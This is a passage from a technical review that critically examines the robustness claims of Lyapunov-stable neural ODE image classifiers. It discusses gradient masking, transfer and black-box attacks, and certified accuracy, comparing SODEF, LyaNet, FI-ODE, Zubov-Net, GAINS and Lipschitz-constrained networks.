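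An attack that doesn't use the equation probably works so well because the perturbed image's features are already outside the right basin when the equation starts. The equation then carries them to a wrong equilibrium as reliably as it carries clean features to the right one.

RobustBench lists another SODEF model, which Kang and colleagues built on a stronger adversarially trained network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 93.73% on clean images and 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adding adversarial images computed with APGD on the base network lowers the robust accuracy to 64.20%, which the leaderboard uses to rank the model. These images fooled SODEF on a further 7% of the test images, where AutoAttack had failed despite having full access to SODEF.

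### How convergence hides the gradient

Gradient masking occurs when a model resists gradient attacks because its gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial images exist nearby. A strongly stable equation can cause this, as the running example dz/dt = z − z³ shows.

For a cat image whose feature starts at z₀ = 1, the derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state is e^(−2T), which is 0.14 at T = 1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at T = 10. The decision regions are the same in both cases, so a longer run only makes an adversarial change harder to find from the final output. With the earlier extractor (z₀ = w·x, ‖w‖₂ = 20), an ℓ2 change of just over 0.05 switches the classification from cat to dog at any T.

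A tiny gradient is not automatically useless. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of each entry, and multiplying w by 2 × 10⁻⁹ leaves all the signs as they were. In exact arithmetic, the attack would still succeed. On a computer, several things can go wrong:

- If the gradient comes from solving a second equation backward in time, an error of 0.001 in that solution is almost half a million times as large as the derivative itself, so the signs may be random.
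- Neural networks usually store numbers in single precision, with about seven significant digits. Starting points of 0.5 and 1 then give exactly the same final state at T = 10, so the attack sees no change in the loss.
- The gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right class. If p rounds to 1, the gradient is exactly zero and PGD doesn't move the image at all.

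With many features, the gradient also may not point toward the nearest border between basins, even when the arithmetic is precise. This can happen when the equation shrinks perturbations much less in some directions than in others, because the gradient then points mainly along the directions that shrink least.

A transfer attack avoids all this. The attacker leaves out the differential equation and lowers z₀ directly, using its constant gradient w. In the running example, this immediately finds the smallest successful change.

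Random changes can work better than following the gradient. If the attacker randomly shifts each of the 3,072 pixel values up or down by 8/255, the feature changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 × 8/255 ≈ 0.63, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The feature must fall by 1 to cross the border, which happens in about 5.5% of tries, so the attacker needs 18 tries on average. Square, the output-only attack in AutoAttack, also makes random changes, but it keeps those that help and builds on them.

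### Signs of masking in SODEF's own results

SODEF's accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack depends strongly on the integration time T. Kang and colleagues measured 4.33% at T = 6 and 78.80% at T = 8.

Better convergence probably doesn't explain such a jump. Suppose that in the running example the final layer outputs "cat" only above 0.5. Then the decision boundary for the starting state is at 0.0014 when T = 6 and 0.0002 when T = 8. Almost no image has a feature between these two values, so increasing T from 6 to 8 changes almost no labels.

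The derivative at z₀ = 1, by contrast, falls from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁷ over the same interval, and 10⁻⁷ is about the resolution of single precision for numbers near 1. SODEF's trained equation converges at different rates, so the agreement in T is a coincidence. But a threshold of this kind would produce a sudden jump, because the attack works until changes in the image affect the loss too little to survive rounding.

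A simple test for gradient masking would be to compute the perturbations at T = 6, where the attack succeeds, and apply them to a model with the same weights that runs until T = 8. If the gradients were merely masked, accuracy would fall back to about 4%.

Two other results show that SODEF's higher robust accuracies overstate its robustness. On CIFAR-10 at T = 10, Square lowered accuracy more than the gradient attacks did, although it had less information about the model. In a transfer test, images computed on another model lowered SODEF's accuracy from 55.59% to 34%. An attacker with full access can also run any attack that needs less access, so a white-box attack that does worse than a transfer attack has failed to find perturbations that exist. Neither result proves that vanishing gradients caused this failure.

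### The reply with a linear equation

In their supplement, Kang and colleagues test for gradient masking on a variant with a linear equation. The white-box attack reduced accuracy to 29.2%, while two transfer attacks reduced it to 43.9% and 51.3%. Without masking, white-box attacks should be more effective than transfer attacks, as they were here.

This is good evidence about the linear variant, but not about the full design. The linear equation only multiplies the features by a fixed matrix, so the gradient of the difference between two class scores is the same at every feature vector, and there are no flat regions around equilibria where the attack could get stuck. In the nonlinear models, the flat regions come from convergence to separate equilibria, so the test leaves out the feature that may cause the masking.

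The stability constraint's ten-point gain among the linear models is still some evidence that it improves robustness, because masking is a less likely explanation there than in the main experiments. But the gain is far smaller than the 75 points claimed for CIFAR-100.

### An earlier stable network that failed

Stable neural ODEs had run into this problem before. In their 2020 paper on obfuscated gradients, Huang and colleagues built SONet, which couples two groups of variables x and z by

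dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx), dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz),

where σ is an increasing activation function and γ a small damping factor. They prove that this equation is Lyapunov-stable for γ > 0. In the experiments, however, they set γ to zero. Without the activation function, the equation then only rotates the combined state (x, z), so a perturbation keeps its length forever. This is stability of the weakest grade.

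The first results still looked excellent. Huang and colleagues replaced only the first layer of a small residual network with such an ODE and trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 91.57% on clean images and 62.35% under 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. The same residual network trained with TRADES reached 76.29% and 45.24%, respectively.

The evaluation also included two attacks that depend less on the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack uses the difference between class scores, and SPSA estimates a gradient from the model's outputs alone.

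| Model | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable equation in every layer | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| Stable equation in first layer only | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| TRADES, no differential equation | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

The adversarially trained network kept most of its accuracy under every attack, while the stable networks lost nearly all of theirs. If Huang and colleagues had used only PGD, even with 1,000 steps, the network with one stable layer would have looked more robust than TRADES.

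They blame the numerical solver. Their networks used adaptive solvers, whose steps change when the image changes slightly. With fixed steps, both the stable design and an ordinary neural ODE had 0% accuracy under PGD. But they trained a separate network for each solver, so the comparison can't separate the solver's effect on the attack from its effect on training. Tightening the error tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 should have made the gradients much more accurate, yet one network's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell only from 71.20% to 63.87%. The CW and SPSA results are convincing whatever the mechanism, but the evidence that adaptive steps are responsible is weaker.

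### LyaNet under a single attack

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues tested LyaNet only with PGD, using ten steps of 2/255. The table shows error rates, so lower numbers are better.

| Dataset | Training | Clean images | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 127/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary neural ODE | 8.66% | 77.9% | 29.85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | LyaNet | 7.9% | 46.33% | 25.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary neural ODE | 18.5% | 75.7% | 38.91% |
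| CIFAR-10 | LyaNet | 17.22% | 58.97% | 38.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary neural ODE | 41.57% | 92.77% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LyaNet | 41.07% | 91.08% | 81.91% |

Under ℓ∞ attacks, LyaNet's training lowered the error by almost 17 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 31 on Fashion-MNIST. It made little difference on CIFAR-100, where LyaNet's error equals that of an ordinary ResNet-18. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that their robustness theorem requires a low error on clean images, which none of the CIFAR-100 models achieves. The variant that samples along trajectories did not become more robust to ℓ∞ attacks on any of the three datasets.

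The ℓ2 results are probably not meaningful. If the attack used the same step size in both norms, its ten steps could move an image by at most 20/255, less than a sixth of the ℓ2 budget. This would explain why an undefended ResNet-18 still classified 60% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

LyaNet's ℓ∞ gain on CIFAR-10 is still uncertain. LyaNet is less exposed to the masking described above, because the image enters the equation itself instead of setting the starting state. In the example dz/dt = a(x) − z with z(0) = 0, the final state is a(x)(1 − e^(−T)), and its derivative with respect to a(x) approaches 1 as T increases. Convergence therefore doesn't hide the gradient here, but masking can have other causes, and ten steps of PGD with one loss function are a weak test. The ordinary neural ODE kept 24% accuracy under this attack, while 20 steps at nearly the same budget reduced the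 accuracy of Huang and colleagues' fixed-step neural ODE to zero.

### ASODE and FxTS-Net

Li and colleagues compare ASODE with earlier designs under PGD. ASODE's accuracy is higher than SODEF's by 1.60 points on MNIST and 1.76 points on CIFAR-10, and higher than TisODE's by 45 and 54 points, respectively. Since PGD can greatly overstate SODEF's robustness, ASODE's small lead over SODEF under PGD is weak evidence of its own robustness.

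ASODE has the same weakness as SODEF in principle. The better its equation pulls a perturbed image back to the clean one, the smaller the gradient becomes, because the output depends less on small changes to the image. An attacker could instead attack the ordinary classifier that follows the equation, then check which of the resulting images also fool the whole model. Square would also be useful because ASODE's equation works on pixels, so the attack would directly test whether a change of a given size can push an image out of the basin.

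The original evaluation of FxTS-Net also relied on gradient attacks. Luo and colleagues tested FxTS-Net again, together with SODEF and LyaNet, when they introduced Zubov-Net. All these models used a ResNet-18 feature extractor and ran until T = 1.

### An undefended network that keeps 52%

Luo and colleagues used five gradient attacks in these tests. FGSM takes a single step, while PGD, BIM, APGD and Jitter take ten steps of ε/8 each. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, first for a budget of 8/255 and then for 16/255.

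| Model | FGSM | PGD | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, undefended | 39.7% / 31.0% | 52.5% / 52.0% | 18.3% / 6.9% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | 41.0% / 32.4% | 52.8% / 52.2% | 18.3% / 7.0% |
| SODEF | 47.5% / 40.9% | 57.4% / 57.2% | 30.0% / 20.0% |
| LyaNet | 49.3% / 48.1% | 55.2% / 55.2% | 30.3% / 20.6% |
| FxTS-Net | 49.8% / 48.2% | 56.4% / 55.9% | 31.8% / 22.1% |
| Zubov-Net | 56.8% / 53.8% | 59.9% / 59.4% | 44.9% / 37.8% |

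The PGD results cannot be accurate measures of robustness. ResNet-18 has no defense, yet it appears to withstand PGD on more than half of the images, and doubling the perturbation budget lowers its accuracy by only half a point. One-step FGSM lowers accuracy far more than ten-step PGD. Jitter, which uses a different loss function, leaves only 6.9% accuracy at 16/255, so the 52% reported under PGD overstates robust accuracy by at least 45 points.

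An ordinary residual network has no equilibrium and no adaptive solver that could mask its gradients, so the problem must lie mainly in how the attack was run. The step size doesn't explain it, because ten steps of ε/8 add up to 1.25ε, enough to move from the clean image to the edge of the budget. A saturated cross-entropy loss could stop PGD on images the network classifies with near certainty, but it should stop FGSM on them too. The attack may have been set up incorrectly, for example in how pixel values were scaled. Luo and colleagues don't comment on the pattern. It also appears on SVHN, where ResNet-18 keeps 69.9% accuracy under PGD at the smaller budget and 69.6% at the larger one.

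In the paper's main comparison, Zubov-Net leads FxTS-Net by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, averaged over all five attacks and both budgets. This average gives a failed attack as much weight as a successful one, whereas a real attacker would use whichever works best. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Zubov-Net's lead in the average is below half a point.

The models do differ in accuracy under Jitter, the most effective of the five attacks on CIFAR-10. At 16/255, SODEF, LyaNet and FxTS-Net keep 13 to 15 points more accuracy than the ordinary neural ODE, and Zubov-Net keeps 31 points more. These gains might be real, or Jitter might also be missing adversarial examples that exist for the stable models. Only attacks of another kind can show which explanation is right.

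### Zubov-Net against transfer, Square and AutoAttack

Luo and colleagues ran three such attacks on CIFAR-10 at 16/255: VNI, Square and the full AutoAttack. VNI is a transfer attack, and they computed its adversarial images on an ordinary neural ODE and a ResNet-18. Proj-NODE, the third model in the table, has a modified equation that makes every state converge to a single equilibrium.

| Model | PGD | VNI (transfer) | Square | AutoAttack |
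|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj-NODE | 56.8% | 19.7% | 16.9% | 3.3% |
| LyaNet | 55.2% | 22.9% | 16.2% | 4.3% |
| Zubov-Net | 59.4% | 23.1% | 24.9% | 6.8% |

An attacker with no knowledge of Zubov-Net's weights can fool it on more than three quarters of the images, and AutoAttack fools it on 93%. In the same comparison, three adversarially trained networks kept accuracies between 12.3% and 25.1% under AutoAttack.

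AutoAttack is strong, but Luo and colleagues also call it adaptive, which usually means that the attacker designed it for a particular defense, as with APGD on SODEF's base network. Zubov-Net's 6.8% accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore still an upper bound that a tailored attack might lower. The budget was also twice the usual 8/255, so we can't tell from this result how well Zubov-Net would do under AutoAttack at 8/255, though it should do better.

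Zubov-Net still outperforms the other stable designs under Square, an attack that does not use gradients. Its accuracy is about eight points higher than Proj-NODE's and nine points higher than LyaNet's. It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from stability, because the comparison includes neither the undefended ResNet-18 nor the ordinary neural ODE.

The gap between PGD and the other attacks doesn't prove that Zubov-Net's equation masks gradients, since PGD also failed on the undefended network. Two further experiments are evidence against the mechanisms suspected in SODEF and SONet. When Luo and colleagues replaced the adaptive solver with Euler's method and fixed steps of 0.1, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 fell only from 59.9% to 57.9%, whereas SONet's fell to zero. When they increased the integration time from 1 to 5, accuracy fell to 57.2%, but vanishing gradients should have made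 it rise, as it did for SODEF.

### Does more stability give more robustness?

In ablation tests, Luo and colleagues removed one part of Zubov-Net's training at a time. The results suggest that Zubov's equation contributes little to the model's gains. Trained with only the classification losses, the model has 42.9% accuracy under Jitter at 8/255, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary neural ODE. Adding the consistency and separation losses raises this to 44.9%. Removing only the consistency loss from the full model lowers accuracy by half a point under Jitter and 1.6 points under PGD. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the classifier built from Lyapunov functions, which replaces the usual linear layer. That classifier may make the model more robust, or it may only make the loss less useful for guiding the attack.

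Another test relaxed Zubov's equation to an inequality, so that the Lyapunov function could fall faster than the equation prescribes. The function's average rate of change along trajectories went from −0.4 to −0.8, which means a stronger pull toward the equilibrium. Accuracy fell on clean images and under all five gradient attacks. The stronger pull clearly did not help, but the differences were mostly around one percentage point, too small to show that it was harmful.

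Stability also adds little to adversarial training. Luo and colleagues trained Zubov-Net with the TRADES loss, and the combined model had 25.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, compared with 25.1% for the best of the three adversarially trained networks without Zubov-Net. Under Square, the lead was 1.9 points. Both gains come from single reported runs and are no larger than the gain SODEF appeared to give a TRADES network before the APGD transfer attack. A natural next test would be to try the same attack on the combined model. The APGD images would be computed with several loss functions on the adversarially trained ResNet-18 without the differential equation.

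## What robustness has been certified, and at what radius?

FI-ODE, an extension of LyaNet, appears to have the highest certified accuracy reported for a Lyapunov-trained classifier on CIFAR-10, 42.27% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. At the same radius, ordinary networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant reach a certified accuracy of 73.2%, or 81.7% with extra training data. No published work seems to report a certified accuracy for SODEF or Zubov-Net at any radius.

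The radius of 0.141 (36/255) is small, less than a third of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker can exceed it by shifting each of the 3,072 pixel values by 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness level.

### Staying in the right region

A set of states is forward invariant if no trajectory leaves it. Every basin of attraction has this property, but a forward-invariant set doesn't have to contain an equilibrium. A forward-invariant set, such as LyaNet's set of low-loss states, is enough for classification if every state in it has the right label.

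In FI-ODE, the state η consists of ten probabilities, one per class. They are never negative and add up to 1, so η moves on what mathematicians call the probability simplex. As in LyaNet, every image starts at the same state, here the center, where all ten probabilities are 0.1. To keep the state on the simplex, Huang and colleagues replace the network's raw output with the nearest vector f that satisfies

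Σ_i f_i = 0 and f_i ≥ −α(η_i), with α(η) = 100(e^(0.02η) − 1) ≈ 2η.

The first condition keeps the sum at 1, and the second stops a probability from falling once it reaches zero.

For an image with label y, the Lyapunov function is

V(η) = 1 − (η_y − max_{i≠y} η_i).

The difference in parentheses is the correct class's lead over the runner-up, so V is 1 on the decision boundary and below 1 where the correct class leads. Nagumo's 1942 theorem implies that the region V ≤ 1 is forward invariant if the velocity f never points out of it at its boundary.

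### The required rate on the boundary

An attack changes f, so the clean image's velocity needs a safety margin. Huang and colleagues require

∇V · f(η, x) ≤ −ε L_V L_f

at every state η on the decision boundary, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V and L_f that of f with respect to the image. As in LyaNet's robustness theorem, a perturbation of length ε adds at most ε L_V L_f to the left side, so the region is still forward invariant.

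The gradient of V has an entry of −1 for the right class, +1 for the runner-up and 0 elsewhere, so L_V = √2. The network's orthogonal layers preserve distances, and its activation functions never increase them. Choosing the nearest permitted vector doesn't increase them either, because the permitted vectors for a given state form a convex set. Hence L_f = 1, and the required rate at ε = 0.141 is 0.141 × √2 ≈ 0.2. That is, whenever the right class is tied for first place, its probability must grow faster than its rival's by at least 0.2 per unit of time.

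With two classes, the decision boundary is the single state (0.5, 0.5). If the correct class's probability rises there at a rate of at least 0.1, the other class's probability falls at least as fast, and the image is certified regardless of how the equation behaves at other states.

This condition is easier to verify than the one in LyaNet's robustness theorem, which must hold at every state the attacked trajectory visits. It also does not involve the integration time T, so it holds for every T, and it can be checked without solving the ODE.

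### Covering the boundary with a grid

With ten classes, the boundary contains infinitely many states, so Huang and colleagues choose a whole number N and check all boundary states whose probabilities are multiples of 1/N. They prove that every boundary state differs from some checked state by at most 1/N in each probability. The proof requires N to be even and not to leave a remainder of 1 when divided by the number of classes.

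A Lipschitz argument can cover the gaps between grid points. If ten entries each differ by at most 1/N, the distance to the nearest grid point is at most √10/N, or 0.079 for N = 40. If f also has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to η, the rate changes by at most √2 × 0.079 ≈ 0.11 over that distance. A rate of 0.31 at every grid point then ensures a rate of 0.2 everywhere on the boundary. A finer grid lowers the extra requirement and certifies more images:

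| N | Grid points | Rate needed at grid points | Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 367,000 | 0.42 | 0% |
| 30 | 5.5 million | 0.35 | 27.40% |
| 40 | 41.3 million | 0.31 | 33.46% |

The Lipschitz constant of 1 for f with respect to η is doubtful. Huang and colleagues derive it from the orthogonal layers, but the lower limit −α(η_i) changes about twice as fast as η_i. Where that limit is active, the constant is at least 2, so the rates needed should be higher than those in the table.

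The main result, 42.27%, does not depend on this constant. Huang and colleagues obtained it with CROWN, a verifier that bounds a network's output over a whole range of inputs, and derived separate bounds for the step that keeps the state on the simplex. CROWN took 240 seconds, compared with 2.8 for the Lipschitz argument. These must be times per image, because one graphics card could not evaluate 41 million states for each of 10,000 images in 2.8 seconds.

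### How the grid grows with the number of classes

The number of grid points is the number of ways to write N as a sum of whole numbers, one per class, such that the right class's number equals the largest of the others. Counting them for N = 40 gives:

| Classes | Grid points for one label |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2,557 |
| 10 | 41 million |
| 20 | about 3 × 10^13 |
| 100 | about 10^33 |

With n classes, the boundary has n − 2 dimensions, so on fine grids the number of grid points to check grows like N^(n−2). N would also have to increase with n to keep the same precision, because the distance to the nearest grid point can be as large as √n/N. The method is therefore practical for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100, unless someone finds a way to check large parts of the boundary at once.

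### What FI-ODE certifies

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. The attack on these models was AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE without Lyapunov training | 69.05% | 56.94% | 16.81% |
| LyaNet with Lipschitz restriction | 73.15% | 64.87% | 41.43% |
| LyaNet with better sampling, no Lipschitz restriction | 82.83% | 74.81% | 0% |
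| FI-ODE | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

FI-ODE's true robust accuracy at this radius is therefore between 42.27% and 67.45%. For about a quarter of the test images, AutoAttack found no adversarial example, but the verifier could not prove that none exists.

On MNIST, FI-ODE has 99.35% accuracy on clean images and certifies 95.75% of images at a radius of 0.1 and 81.65% at 0.2. Huang and colleagues compare it with monotone equilibrium networks, which are related to neural ODEs. One method for certifying those networks reached 83.09% and 50.56% at the same radii, and less than 7.37% on CIFAR-10. A slower method certified 99 of 100 MNIST images at 0.1, so FI-ODE does not clearly lead at that radius.

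### Which ingredient matters?

Lyapunov training raises certified accuracy from 16.81% to 41.43%. It applies LyaNet's loss to random states on the simplex. FI-ODE's improved sampling gradually shifts these states into the region where the correct class ranks first, since states outside it don't affect the certificate. This adds only 0.84 points of certified accuracy but more than five points of accuracy on clean images.

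Without the Lipschitz restriction, the same training produces no certificates, although that model has the highest accuracy on clean images and under attack. The limits on f prevent the correct class's lead from growing faster than about 2 per unit of time on the decision boundary. Certification at a radius of 0.141 requires a rate of 0.2 × L_f, which exceeds 2 once the bound on L_f is above 10. For an unrestricted network, that bound is the product of the layer norms and is normally far larger than 10, so more Lyapunov training could not produce a certificate.

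The unrestricted model's robust accuracy at this radius could be anywhere from zero to 74.81%, since the certified 0% is only a lower bound. But a large lead for the top score does not by itself show that a prediction is robust. In an example from *Lipschitz Thinking*, an ordinary 56-layer residual network's top score for a CIFAR-10 image was 10.2 above the next one, yet an ℓ2 change of about 0.07 eliminated this lead. For the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

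### The same certificate from a single evaluation

FI-ODE's certificate is no stronger than one that needs only a single evaluation of f. All ten classes are tied at the starting state, so it lies on every class's decision boundary. The boundary condition therefore applies there, and it requires the correct class's entry of f to exceed every other entry by at least 0.2.

The same trained network can also be used as an ordinary classifier that evaluates f once, at the starting state, and chooses the class with the largest entry. Since L_f = 1, a perturbation of length 0.141 can reduce the difference between two entries by at most 0.2. This simpler classifier is therefore certified at the same radius for every image that FI-ODE certifies, and possibly for more. Its certified accuracy is at least 42.27%, and establishing this does not require checking 41 million states.

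With two classes, the two classifiers always agree, because the state moves along a line and its initial direction determines the label. With ten classes, solving the equation can correct a wrong initial direction, which may improve accuracy on clean images. But this certificate cannot show that solving the equation makes the classifier more robust. Huang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the single evaluation, which would be easy to measure.

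Lyapunov training still helped, because it gave the network a larger margin at the starting state. This may be the same effect that any loss rewarding a large margin would have.

Forward invariance is more useful in the FI-ODE paper's main application, a controller that keeps a segway upright. The segway can start anywhere in a safe set, so checking a single state is not enough. Huang and colleagues certified that the segway never leaves this set, even if each physical parameter is off by up to 2%. This was feasible because the state has only three dimensions, so a grid can cover the set's boundary. In tests with 1,000 adversarially chosen starts and parameters, all trajectories stayed in the set, while only about half did with a controller trained the standard way.

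### Ordinary networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

The single-evaluation certificate is the standard one for Lipschitz-constrained networks. If a network's scores have the Lipschitz constant L, no ℓ2 change smaller than

(top score − second score) / (√2 L)

can alter the label. Researchers build such networks mostly from orthogonal layers, which keep L at 1, and train them for a large gap between the scores.

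Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to networks with more than a billion parameters. They replaced convolutions with operations that shift parts of the image sideways and preserve lengths exactly, and they trained the weight matrices with updates that keep them orthogonal. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with earlier ones. BRONet comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), and the Cayley network is from 2021.

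| Network | Generated training images | Clean images | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FI-ODE | no | 78.3% | 42.3% |
| Cayley network | no | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| BRONet | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |

The Cayley network is the most informative comparison because FI-ODE uses the same kind of orthogonal layer. Its certified accuracy is 19 points higher than FI-ODE's, even though it is less accurate on clean images. The two networks differ in size and training, so the differential equation may not account for the whole gap. But FI-ODE's certificate is at a disadvantage because it requires the lead to grow everywhere on the boundary, including at states that no trajectory from the center would reach.

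The gap is wider at larger radii. With generated training images, LipNeXt reaches 55.8% certified accuracy at 108/255, which is higher than FI-ODE's at 36/255. LipNeXt also reaches 55.2% at 36/255 on CIFAR-100, a dataset for which FI-ODE's grid would be infeasibly large.

Certifying robustness at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is still difficult for ordinary networks too. The best methods in the BRONet paper's comparison certify 35.3% of CIFAR-10 images at that budget, with about 50% accuracy on clean images.

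Rounding errors or bugs in the code can invalidate any of these certificates. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a flawed program that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common error is to estimate a layer's norm with a method that approaches the true value from below, which makes the certified radius too large. Orthogonal layers largely avoid this error because their norm is known to be 1, up to rounding.

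### Certifying the solver's steps

FI-ODE's certificate applies to the exact solution of the equation, but a solver with coarse steps could jump across the boundary. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents GAINS, a method that certifies the solver's output instead. GAINS does not use Lyapunov functions or any other form of stability.

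Adaptive solvers make certification difficult because each image leads to its own sequence of step sizes. GAINS restricts the solver to keeping its step size or multiplying or dividing it by a fixed factor, such as 2. When the attacker can choose from a range of images, more than one of these options may be possible at each step, so the number of paths grows exponentially with the integration time T. GAINS merges all paths that reach the same time with the same step size, which reduces the growth to roughly quadratic. It then bounds the state along all the paths and checks whether the correct class always has the highest score. Training minimizes the worst loss that these bounds allow.

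In a standard neural ODE, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 changed the solver's sequence of steps for 98.9% of MNIST images.

The results below are for the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

| Dataset | Training | Clean images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | standard | 98.8% | 23.2% | 0% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 99.2% | 95.4% | 0% |
| MNIST | GAINS | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
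| Fashion-MNIST | standard | 88.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial | 80.9% | 70.2% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | GAINS | 75.1% | 65.7% | 62.5% |

The adversarially trained networks may be quite robust, but the computed bounds are too loose to prove it. GAINS reduces this problem by training the network to have tight bounds, but this lowers clean accuracy by 3 points on MNIST and by more than 13 on Fashion-MNIST.

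The strongest certificate for a neural ODE on MNIST comes from GAINS, a method that does not rely on stability. When trained for larger perturbations, GAINS certifies 79.7% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, while FI-ODE certifies 81.65% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.2. The percentages are similar, but if both groups scale pixel values from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ budget allows far more, including every change of ℓ2 length 0.2 and others up to 28 times as long. Zeqiri and colleagues report no results for CIFAR-10.

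Newer certified neural ODE classifiers are hard to find. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) bounds how much the equation can magnify a change to its starting state and adjusts the weights to keep the magnification moderate. Its tests on CIFAR-10 use single-step gradient attacks, so they provide no certified accuracy.

### What would it take to certify SODEF or Zubov-Net?

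Kang et al. report only accuracies under attack for SODEF. Huang et al. and Zeqiri et al. both describe its robustness as empirical. For Zubov-Net, Luo et al. call their radius formula a certified margin, but they evaluate the trained networks only with attacks and random noise.

FI-ODE's method would not transfer directly to either design. Both designs solve their equations in feature spaces with hundreds of dimensions, where no grid can cover the boundary of a region, and the image determines the starting state. A certificate would therefore need a feature extractor with a small, known Lipschitz constant, which orthogonal layers could provide. It would also need a proof that trajectories from all features the attacker can produce end with the right label.

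Randomized smoothing would avoid both requirements, because it works for any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and takes a vote. If the top class wins a share p_A of the votes in the long run, and the second class wins p_B, no ℓ2 change smaller than

(σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the outcome, where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.141 requires the right class to win about 71% of the votes if the second class gets all the rest.

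The certificate would hold for the vote over noisy copies rather than for SODEF or Zubov-Net itself. It would also be probabilistic, because the vote shares must be estimated from a finite number of copies, each of which requires solving the equation again. But it would allow a fair test of stability, since researchers could train the same feature extractor with and without the stable equation, using the same noise, and compare the certified accuracies. Gradient masking could not distort the result, because smoothing uses no gradients.

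## Does the approach work for graphs, outlier detection and equilibrium models?

Researchers have applied stable equilibria to outlier detection, graph networks and equilibrium models (networks defined by a fixed point), and report large gains in robustness to attacks in all three. None of their guarantees specifies how large a change to the input the model can withstand, and the attacks used in testing range from thorough to very weak.

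### AROS: a stable equilibrium for outliers

An outlier detector flags images that belong to none of its training classes by giving them higher scores than familiar images. An attacker can perturb images to raise the scores of familiar ones and lower those of outliers. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) presents AROS, a detector that is meant to drive familiar images and outliers to different stable equilibria.

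AROS starts from WideResNet-70-16, a large residual network adversarially trained as a classifier on in-distribution images only. Mirzaei and Mathis remove its last layer and use the rest as the feature extractor. They have no real outliers to train on, so they fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and sample fake outliers where its density is below 0.001. They then train a neural ODE with T = 5 and a two-class orthogonal layer to separate real features from fake ones, using a loss modeled on SODEF's. The outlier score is the predicted probability of the outlier class.

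A fixed density threshold means little in high dimensions. For 640 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, the density is about 10^−255 even at the center of the class, so every sample would count as an outlier. This may be why Mirzaei and Mathis found that changing the threshold hardly mattered.

The printed loss also reverses a sign, penalizing exp(−Σ A_ii) where SODEF penalizes exp(Σ A_ii). This is probably a misprint, but if the code does the same, training encourages unstable equilibria, which repel nearby states.

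The results are in AUROC, the probability that a random outlier gets a higher score than a random familiar image, so guessing gives 50%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, AROS reaches 88.2% on clean images and 80.1% under 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255. The best earlier detector under this attack, RODEO, falls from 75.6% to 37.8%. AutoAttack lowers AROS to 78.9%, and Adaptive AutoAttack, a general-purpose attack despite its name, lowers it to 76.4%.

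Mirzaei and Mathis also replaced one component at a time:

| Version | Clean images | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| Cross-entropy instead of the Lyapunov loss | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Backbone without adversarial training | 90.1% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary final layer | 85.6% | 67.3% |
| Random noise as fake outliers | 85.3% | 76.5% |

Without the Lyapunov loss, the detector's 42-point lead over RODEO disappears. The detector even does worse than an adversarially trained classifier with a standard outlier score, which reaches 27.8%.

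The version without adversarial training scores twice as high under PGD as the adversarially trained classifier, so explanations such as a robust backbone are insufficient. The score also raises a doubt about the attack. A tiny pixel change can usually move a normally trained extractor's features a long way, and no equation can separate an outlier from a familiar image once their features coincide. Either the equation corrects large shifts in the features, or it masks the gradient, as SODEF's equation seems to do.

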